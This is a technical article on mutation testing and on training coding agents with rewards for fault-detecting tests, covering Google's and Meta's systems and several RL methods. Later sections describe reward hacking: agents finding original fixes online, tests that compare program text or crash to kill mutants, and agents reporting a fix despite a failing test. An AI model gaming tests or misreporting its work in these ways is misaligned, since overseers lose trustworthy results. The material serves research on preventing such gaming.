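Trying to kill equivalent mutants wastes time, but surviving mutants that look equivalent may be real faults. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* examined 65 mutants that had passed even the reference tests and judged only nine to be equivalent. It judged another 49 to be real bugs that the tests had missed, and the other seven to depend on how one read the task.

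Flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code, inflate the score. As *FlakiMe* (2019) explains, such a test may pass on the original and fail on a mutant, which then counts as killed. Suppose ten tests reach each mutant and each fails at random in 1% of runs. Nearly all of them will pass the control run, but about one in ten mutants that should survive will be counted as killed, raising a true score of 70% to about 73%. Counting a kill only when the same test fails again on a second run reduces false kills to about one in a thousand of the mutants that should survive, but requires an extra run for every kill.

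Getting the tests to run can be harder than finding the machine time. Goel and colleagues lost only 21 mutants to their limit on runs, but they dropped 116 tasks, most of them because of differences in the test environment. In their deletion experiment, they reran 2,945 test commands recovered from the agents' records, and 450 didn't pass reliably. Some depended on temporary settings that the agent never saved, and others used a different test runner from the agent's.

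Mutants tested in parallel can interfere with one another if they share a copy of the code. Barnes suggests using Git to give each mutant its own working copy, but still expects mutation testing to be the bottleneck in thorough test suites.

Someone also has to review the surviving mutants. In an example with 120 mutants and a 70% score, 36 survive. If a developer spends three minutes on each, the review takes almost two hours, compared with 4 minutes of machine time. An agent uses tokens instead, so MuTON stores its results in a database, where the agent can look up the uncaught mutants in one file without reading the whole log. Trail of Bits says that having an agent review filtered results already gives "80% of the insights for 1% of the manual work", but offers no measurements to support this. The company also wants agents to stop and ask a person when they can't tell whether a surviving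 mutant reveals a missing test or an existing bug.

### Mutants in code review at Google

Google has made mutation testing practical mainly by skipping most of the possible mutants. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that more than 24,000 developers had used. When a developer submits a change for review, the service mutates only changed lines that a test reaches, makes at most one mutant per line, and runs the relevant tests on all the mutants in parallel. It then shows some of the mutants that the tests missed as comments beside the code, with at most seven for each file in the change.

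In a sample of 5,000 changes, ordinary mutation testing would have produced a median of 820 mutants per change. Limiting it to one mutant per line reduced the median to 77, and excluding code that developers don't consider worth testing reduced it to 7. The exclusions were needed because developers initially called 85% of the reported mutants unproductive. One such mutant changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could catch it, but that test would fail whenever somebody tuned the program's memory use. Google's engineers added over a hundred rules against mutants like this, starting with log messages, time limits and configuration flags, and the share rated useful rose from 15% to 89%. Developers rated only about 3% of the mutants they saw, so the 89% may not represent the rest. Some rules rely on a function's name and may hide a useful mutant.

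Google doesn't compute a mutation score, because developers found no way to act on one, but they do seem to act on individual mutants. Developers who saw more mutants wrote more tests, and later mutants in the same files survived less often, although projects weren't randomly assigned to the service. For 70% of the 1,502 bugs, mutation testing of the faulty code would have produced a mutant that survived the existing tests but was killed by the test added with the fix. Finding this took almost 400,000 mutants and over 33 million runs of groups of tests, which shows why Google doesn't try every mutant in daily use.

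### Tests for review at Meta

Meta's engineers review the tests that its ACH system writes, but don't have to look at the mutants. A test that fails on a mutant proves that the mutant isn't equivalent, so equivalent mutants use up computation but take none of the engineers' time. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes applying ACH to 10,795 classes (units of program code). ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, but a quarter of them were identical to the original code. After further filtering, 4,660 remained, and these led to 571 new tests. Nearly half of the new tests ran no lines that the existing tests didn't already run, so a filter based on coverage would have discarded them.

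Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed. The rate was 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp. Foster and colleagues think this difference may reflect the teams' different habits. Reviewers considered 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, but accepted many of the others because they covered an awkward case or untested code.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that looks for bugs in a change before it is merged. It writes tests that pass on the *old* code and fail on the new, then checks whether the difference is intended. It runs overnight on spare machines, and only on changes that another program has flagged as risky. Automatic judges reduced the number of failures that people had to review by about 70%. The team then reported failures to 41 engineers. Eight of the reports were real bugs, four of them serious,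 and the other 33 were false alarms. Since dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes, according to the engineers, one real bug in five reports is a good return on their time.

### When each measure is worth its price

For a bug fix, the run on the old code usually takes seconds, so there is rarely a good reason to skip it. For a new feature, that run reveals little, and coverage is the better first check. Either way, it makes sense to do the quick checks before planting any faults.

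Mutation testing is worth more if the tests will stay in the project for years, or if a mistake would do serious damage and nobody will read the patch closely. An agent can run all the mutants if there are only a dozen. On a larger patch, one mutant per changed line and a short list of surviving mutants will probably give the agent most of the information it can use.

A precise score for a single patch is seldom worth the effort. Comparing agents needs fewer mutants per patch, because sampling errors average out over many patches. With 30 mutants per patch, sampling adds an error of about 8 points to a single patch's score, but less than 1 point to the average over 100 patches.

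## Can the measure serve as a training reward?

Measuring sensitivity after the fact improves one test at a time. If training could reward sensitivity directly, the model might write better tests from the start. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Most of the systems in this section use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the procedure compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

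advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If one of eight attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 0.875 and theirs is −0.125. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

The obvious rewards favor empty tests. A reward for running a test is the same for a test without assertions as for a good one. A reward for passing tests is worse. If 70% of an agent's patches are correct and each pass gives a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7 with a perfect test, which passes only on correct patches, and 1 with a test that has no assertions, which always passes.

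A better reward runs the test on faulty code and gives credit when the test fails. But a test with a misspelled import would also earn that credit, so the test must also pass on correct code. Untrained models tend to get worse at one of these when they get better at the other. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) reports that models told to break a faulty program more often find an input that exposes the fault, but also more often state the wrong expected output. The scoring program can check both conditions during training because it has the reference fix, which the agent never sees.

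### Rewarding fail-to-pass tests

Tao and colleagues used this kind of reward to train the test-writing agent in ExecCritic, a small Qwen model. The scoring program runs each submitted test on the old code, on the reference fix and on up to eight candidate patches that the task tests have already sorted into correct and faulty. From the candidates it computes balanced accuracy, which combines the sensitivity *s* and the false-alarm rate *a*:

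balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches accepted + share of faulty patches rejected) = ½ × (1 − *a* + *s*)

A test that rejects correct and faulty patches equally often scores ½. The reward then depends on both checks:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
| Passes on the old code, or fails on the reference fix | 0 |
| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
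| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Take the shop's two-part fix and suppose there are eight candidate patches, four of them correct. Of the faulty ones, two still charge the fee on an order of 10, one waives it on every order, and one repairs the fee but forgets the banner. An agent that keeps adding assertions to its test would earn the following:

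| Test | Correct accepted | Faulty rejected | Balanced accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(10)` is 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| … and `fee(9)` is 5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| … and `banner(10)` is "Free delivery" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| … and `fee(10)` is an integer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Requiring an integer halves the reward because one of the correct patches returns 0.0. The test that `fee(20)` is 0 earns nothing because it passes on the old code. The candidate patches also limit what a test can earn. If none of them is correct, the formula counts the share of correct patches accepted as zero, so even an excellent test gets only 0.2.

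Before using this reward, Tao and colleagues trained the model to imitate 5,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This raised its rate of fail-to-pass tests on SWE-bench Verified from 22.2% to 39.6%, and doubling the number of examples brought no further gain. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 62.2%. When they skipped the imitation, the reward stayed low and erratic, probably because whole groups of attempts failed, leaving no successes to compare with the failures.

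The choice of examples also mattered. After imitating GPT-5.6-sol, whose recorded attempts did not include its reasoning, the model reached 35.4%, and reinforcement learning then added less than a percentage point. The two sets of examples differed both in the teacher and in whether its reasoning was included, so either could explain the difference in results. These success rates don't show how much the extra reward for balanced accuracy contributed, because a test can be fail-to-pass without earning that reward.

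Tao and colleagues trained the repair agent separately. During training it gets feedback from one fixed test, and its reward depends on that test and the full set of task tests:

| Final patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | 0 |
| Fails the fixed test | 0.1 |
| Passes the fixed test but not all the task tests | 0.2 |
| Passes everything after a revision | 1.0 |
| Passes everything at the first attempt | 1.5 |

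The bonus for a correct first attempt discourages the agent from submitting unfinished work and waiting for feedback. With the bonus, 68.3% of first patches were correct, compared with 66.4% without it.

With both agents trained, the system solved 72.6% of the tasks, up from 61.2% for the original repair agent without a test:

| Source of the test | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
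| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original test writer | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test writer | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| The benchmark | 69.4% | 77.6% |

About 7 of the 11.4 points come from better first patches. The trained test writer adds the other 4.3, whereas the original one would have lowered the trained repair agent's score by 3.7. Part of the gain may also come from the extra computation needed to write tests and revise patches.

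The fixed test came from the benchmark. When the repair agent trained on generated tests instead, the final result was 70.9%, a loss of 1.7 points. One possible reason is that the reward table gives 0.1 to a correct patch that a generated test wrongly rejects, but 0.2 to a faulty patch that passes. The loss is still small for a method that doesn't need the benchmark's tests as feedback, although it does need them to compute the final reward.

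### Rewarding newly killed mutants

A collection of correct and faulty patches takes a lot of work to assemble, while a program can make mutants of any function. Rewarding the mutation score of a whole set of tests has a drawback, though, because a redundant test shares in the reward that the others earned. In MIST-RL, Zhu and colleagues therefore reward each new test only for the mutants that earlier tests left alive. If *H* is the set of mutants killed so far and *M* is the set that the new test kills, the test's contribution is

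Δ = the sum of the weights of the mutants in *M* but not in *H*

Mutants in more complex code have higher weights. The reward has three cases:

- If the test fails on the original function, the model gets a penalty and the attempt ends.
- If the test passes but kills nothing new, the model gets a penalty that grows with the number of tests already written.
- Otherwise the reward is *αQ* + *β*Δ, where *α* and *β* are fixed weights and *Q* favors specific assertions, such as exact equality, over vague ones.

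In the shop example, once a test asserts that `fee(20)` is 0, adding an assertion about `fee(30)` would bring a penalty, while adding one about `fee(10)` would earn a reward for detecting the boundary mutants. *Q* has an upper limit so that the model can't keep raising it by adding assertions.

On HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, this training raised the share of mutants killed from 45.5% to 74.0%. When the reward ignored what earlier tests had killed, the share was 65.1%. Without the growing penalty, the share stayed high, but the average test set had 14.2 tests instead of 6.1. One exercise asks whether rotating a list can sort it, and one mutant skipped rotations by one place. The original model tested longer lists that needed either no rotation or a rotation by two places. The trained model wrote a test with the list [2, 1], which needs a rotation by exactly one place.

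Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, have the model write the whole set of tests at once. If *c* is the share of tests that pass on the correct function and *m* is the mutation score, the basic reward is

*q* = 0.2*c* + 0.8*m*

They give no weight to coverage, because tests with weak assertions would earn it too. They add a bonus for short sets of tests. Among the eight attempts at the same function, a set gets the bonus unless another set scores at least as high with no more tests, and either scores higher or has fewer tests. For example, a set of three tests that scores 0.6 loses the bonus if another set of three scores 0.7, but not if the set that scores 0.7 has five tests.

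The training also adjusts the credit for each test within a set. Suppose a set has three tests, which are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants respectively. Their shares are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, with an average of 0.14. The procedure subtracts this average from each share, which gives +0.26, −0.12 and −0.14, and adds half of each result to the advantage of that test's text. The model becomes more likely to write tests like the first and less likely to write tests like the other two.

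This finer feedback seems to matter a lot. On Python functions chosen because their tests had not leaked into training data, the original 4-billion-parameter model killed 14.5% of mutants, and training with *q* alone raised this only to 18.9%. Huang and colleagues' own method raised it to 49.9% with an average of 2.6 tests. When they trained the same model with MIST-RL's method, it reached 31.3% with an average of 4.7. On a set of programming-contest problems, they replaced the mutants with wrong programs that people had submitted. Tests from the model trained with their method caught 44.6% of these, compared with 11.6% before training and 32.4% for MIST-RL, so what the model learned from mutants also helped it catch human mistakes.

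The gain came with more false alarms than MIST-RL produced. On the correct function, 68.8% of tests passed, compared with 72.7% for MIST-RL, and on a benchmark of larger projects the figures were 57.6% and 85.0%. A set containing a wrong test can still score higher on *q* than a fully valid set. Four valid tests that kill 80% of mutants earn 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84. If one of four tests is wrong and the other three kill 90%, the set earns 0.15 + 0.72 = 0.87, even though it would reject every correct program. The training also penalizes the individual test that fails, but evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

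A stricter rule would avoid this. *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026) trains a model to plan tests for computer hardware, and gives a plan credit for detecting mutants only if the correct design passes.

MIST-RL and *Ockhamareto* also show the model the correct function while it writes its tests. This rewards the model for copying the code's output into assertions, which produces fault-enforcing tests when the code is wrong.

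### Mutating the agent's own patch

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model to write a patch and a test together. After each attempt, their system makes altered versions of the agent's own patch, some by fixed rules and some with a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8. It keeps only the versions that the task tests reject and adds any faulty patches from other attempts at the same task. The reward is

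*R* = 3*C* + *V* + 0.4*E* + 0.2*P*

*C* is 1 if the patch is correct and 0 otherwise. *E* rewards attempts that edit plausible and varied places in the code, and *P* rewards reproducing the bug before editing. *V* grades the test and has three parts:

- the share of the faulty versions that the test rejects
- a bonus of 0.5 if it rejects all of them
- a deduction of 0.5 if the test accepts the agent's own patch when that patch is faulty, or 0.25 if it rejects the patch when it is correct

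The terms other than 3*C* can together differ by at most 2.6 between two attempts, so a correct patch always gets a higher reward than a faulty one, however good the faulty patch's test is.

In one example, a patch for Matplotlib changed eleven lines, and the system made eight faulty versions of it, with errors that included wrong boundaries, wrong values and faulty control flow. The agent's test rejected all eight, so *V* was 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the attempt earned 4.5 before the small terms. A shallow test that only checked that the reported error was gone would have caught at most one version. If it caught one, *V* would have been 0.125 and the total 3.125. If the patch itself had been faulty and the shallow test had accepted it, *V* would have been −0.375.

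The training also gives extra credit to the assertions that caught the faults. Each fault is worth a fixed amount, split equally among the assertions that caught it. For example, if each fault is worth 1 unit and two assertions catch the same fault, each receives 0.5 units. If one of them also catches a second fault that the other misses, its total is 1.5 units. An assertion therefore receives less credit for catching a fault that others also caught than for catching one that they missed.

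Mohsin and colleagues tested the model on 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks that they had kept out of its training. The last column below gives the share of correct patches among those that the model's tests accepted. The patches came from a fixed collection in which, judging by the published rates, about one in ten was correct.

| Training | Tasks solved at the first attempt | Accepted patches that were correct |
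|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Imitation | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Imitation, then a reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| The same, plus a reward for the test | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, plus credit for individual assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| The full reward without the faulty versions | 38.1% | 29.5% |

Removing the faulty versions lowered the solve rate by 4.9 points, or about 13 of the 270 tasks. The model then did slightly worse than with a reward for correct patches alone, by about four tasks. Rewarding a test seems to help little unless the reward depends on whether the test can catch faults.

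Reinforcement learning also raised the median number of assertions per test from zero to 11. When the researchers kept the original model's patches and used only the trained model's tests to choose among them, the solve rate rose from 31.9% to 36.5%, so better tests helped even without better patches. When they shifted weight from correct patches to tests, the share of accepted patches that were correct rose to 43.2%, but the solve rate fell to 38.9%.

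### One agent plants bugs and another repairs them

In Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the model makes its own training tasks. The system, SSR, gives one model two roles:

1. As the bug planter, the model explores a working code base, finds out how to run the tests and breaks the program.
2. It deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug.
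3. The system checks that tests which used to pass now fail, and that weakening the tests hides some of these failures. It also restores each altered file by itself, which must make at least one failing test pass.
4. As the repairer, the model receives the missing tests as its description of the task and makes several attempts to fix the bug.

The third step uses the old-code check in reverse. The original program is the correct version, and a bug is valid only if existing tests give different results on the original and the buggy program.

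The repairer earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The planter's reward depends on *p*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

| Planted bug | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the system's checks | −1 |
| No attempt repairs it, or every attempt does | −0.8 |
| Some attempts repair it | 1 − 1.8*p* |

If the model attempts each bug eight times, a bug it repairs once earns the planter 0.775, and one it repairs seven times earns −0.575. So the planter earns the most from bugs that are hard but not impossible. SSR raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It also did better than training on human-prepared issues and tests in the same code bases. These scores measure repair, not whether the model became better at writing tests.

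UTRL trains a test writer to catch a code writer's bugs, and trains the code writer to pass the tests. Bruches and colleagues report that a small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than one trained on examples, and better tests than the much larger GPT-4.1. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) says that UTRL rewards a test both for being valid and for telling good code from bad. Another survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), notes that UTRL still requires reference programs during training. Without them, the test writer could earn its reward by rejecting everything the code writer produces.

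*ATGen* (2025) also trains a test writer adversarially, then uses its tests to choose among candidate programs and to reward a separate code-writing model. When the tests are used as a reward, their faults carry over into that model's training.

### When the scoring tests are wrong

These rewards for writing and repairing code depend on a test or reference program to decide which code is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes what happens when that test or program is flawed. The team builds training tasks from pull requests and requires each task's tests to be fail-to-pass. Even so, some tests check behavior unrelated to the task description, and some expect a spelling mistake that the original developer made. Such tests reject correct patches, and other tests reward faulty ones.

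The team had a model read each task's description, code and tests, and remove tasks where the description was unclear or the tests didn't match it. Compared with human labels, the model was right 76% of the time when it judged that a task's tests matched, and it identified 87% of the tasks whose tests did match. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. According to the filter, tasks the model never solved were more often flawed, so selecting difficult tasks for training may also select bad tests.

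An agent can also pass a sound test by cheating, for example by finding the original fix online. The team added a monitor that watched for such behavior during training and reduced the reward when it found any. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone watching only that rate would have preferred the model that cheated. Since the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, some of the decline in cheating could also reflect behavior that it failed to recognize, although the team updated it during training as reviewers found new tricks.

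### How a model could game a reward for sensitivity

Even with sound scoring tests, a model may find ways to kill mutants without writing useful tests:

| Way to earn the reward | Countermeasure | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash on faulty versions | Count only failed assertions | Yes, and it helped |
| Require incidental details | Run the test on several correct patches | Yes, and it helped |
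| Compare the program's text | Run the test on correct code written differently | Not directly |
| Learn the habits of one mutant generator | Use several sources of faults | Yes, with partial success |
| Plant faults that are too easy | Reward difficulty, or ask for larger faults | Yes, and asking worked better |

Mohsin and colleagues count only failed assertions as detections. When they also counted crashes, the solve rate fell from 43.0% to 39.6%. Tao and colleagues handle a related problem by excluding an attempt from training if one of the candidate patches can't run properly, so a broken environment never counts as a successful rejection.

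A reward for killing mutants doesn't discourage tests that require incidental details, but balanced accuracy does if the correct candidate patches differ in those details. In their main experiment, Mohsin and colleagues gave credit to individual assertions without penalizing those that reject correct patches. When they added that penalty, the share of correct patches that the tests accepted rose from 78% to 84%, and the solve rate rose slightly, to 43.3%. STING's behavior-preserving rewrites of the reference fix could supply more correct patches where few real ones exist.

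An agent could cheat more thoroughly with a test that reads the program's text. After writing a patch, it could assert that the file matches the patch exactly. The test would pass on that patch, fail on the old code and reject every mutant, without checking what the program does. Mohsin and colleagues verify that a test runs the changed lines, but the test could satisfy that rule by calling the function once. Running the test on other correct patches would expose the trick, since the test would reject them all.

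Wei and colleagues discuss related strategies in theory. A bug planter that controls the tests could set the repairer's success rate by making them fail at random. Requiring the same result on every run would not prevent this, because a test could compute an arbitrary but fixed result from the program's text. They suggest basing the tasks on varied real code and stopping the self-play before the planter drifts far from its instructions. Running each test twice and blocking access to source files would be more direct, although some legitimate tests need to read those files.

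The training can also teach a model to catch one kind of artificial fault. Mohsin and colleagues measured how often the trained model's tests rejected faults that were increasingly unlike those in its training:

| Source of the faults | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Rules used in training | 91% |
| Rules kept out of training | 84% |
| A model kept out of training | 79% |
| Real faulty patches by other systems | 74% |

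The score on familiar mutants therefore overstated performance on real faulty patches by 17 points. But the training did generalize, since the model stayed 11 to 12 points ahead of its imitation-only version on every source. Varied faults also helped, raising the solve rate from 40.4% with rule-based mutants alone to 43.0%. *LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends evaluating a trained test writer similarly, with its training frozen, on new tasks and on faults from independent sources, including other families of code-writing models.

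Planted faults can also be so easy that almost any test or repair handles them. When Wei and colleagues asked only for bugs, the planter settled on one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the repairer learned the least. Telling the planter to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing in reversals of real historical changes worked best. Rewarding difficult bugs worked about as well as rewarding any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate based on a few attempts is too noisy for the planter to learn what makes a bug difficult.

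### Does the training carry over to everyday work?

The skill carries over to new tasks, within limits. Reinforcement learning raised the solve rate of Mohsin and colleagues' model about as much in unfamiliar projects as in those it had trained on. ExecCritic's test writer, trained only on Python, wrote fail-to-pass tests for 66.7% of Rust tasks and 58.3% of C++ tasks, but for only 26.1% of C tasks and 2.4% of Java tasks.

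Users seldom ask for a test, so the training is most valuable if it also makes an agent check its work without being told. ExecCritic can't show whether it does, because its test writer only writes tests. Mohsin and colleagues report how often their agent ran tests during repairs, but only before training and after imitation. On SWE-bench Verified the rate was 92.1% both times. On SWE-bench Pro it rose from 31.1% to 37.8%, and the share of attempts with a test run after the fix rose from 11.1% to 18.5%. Both measurements were taken before the agent received any reward for catching faults, so they don't show how that reward affects unprompted checking.

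Training makes a passing test better evidence that a patch is correct. On the fixed collection of patches, the untrained model's tests accepted 68% of the correct patches and 30% of the faulty ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that a patch was correct by about 2.3. After the full training, the tests accepted 80% of the correct patches and 12.6% of the faulty ones, raising that factor to about 6.3. If an agent's patches are right 43% of the time, a pass would then raise the probability that a patch is correct to about 83%. Using the rates for real faulty patches by other systems, that probability would be only about 69%. An agent's own patches could be even harder to judge, since it may make the same mistake in the test as in the patch.

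Mohsin and colleagues deduct points when a test's verdict is wrong, but their reward doesn't depend on what the agent tells its user in its closing message. An agent could see its test fail, report that the bug is fixed and lose no points. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, does audit for agents that present a test that can't fail as proof of their work. The audit records this as a reporting fault, which isn't enough by itself to class the attempt as cheating.

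A reward could also cover the agent's report. Suppose the agent had to state the probability that its patch is correct, and its penalty was the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the patch is correct, 0 if not). An agent that is right 70% of the time and has no useful check does best by always saying 70%, for an average penalty of 0.21. If it always claimed certainty, its average penalty would be 0.30. With a check that catches 80% of faults and raises no false alarms, it could say 92% after a pass and 0% after a failure, which would reduce the average penalty to about 0.055. Rewarding accurate reports would therefore also give the agent a reason to write tests that can fail.
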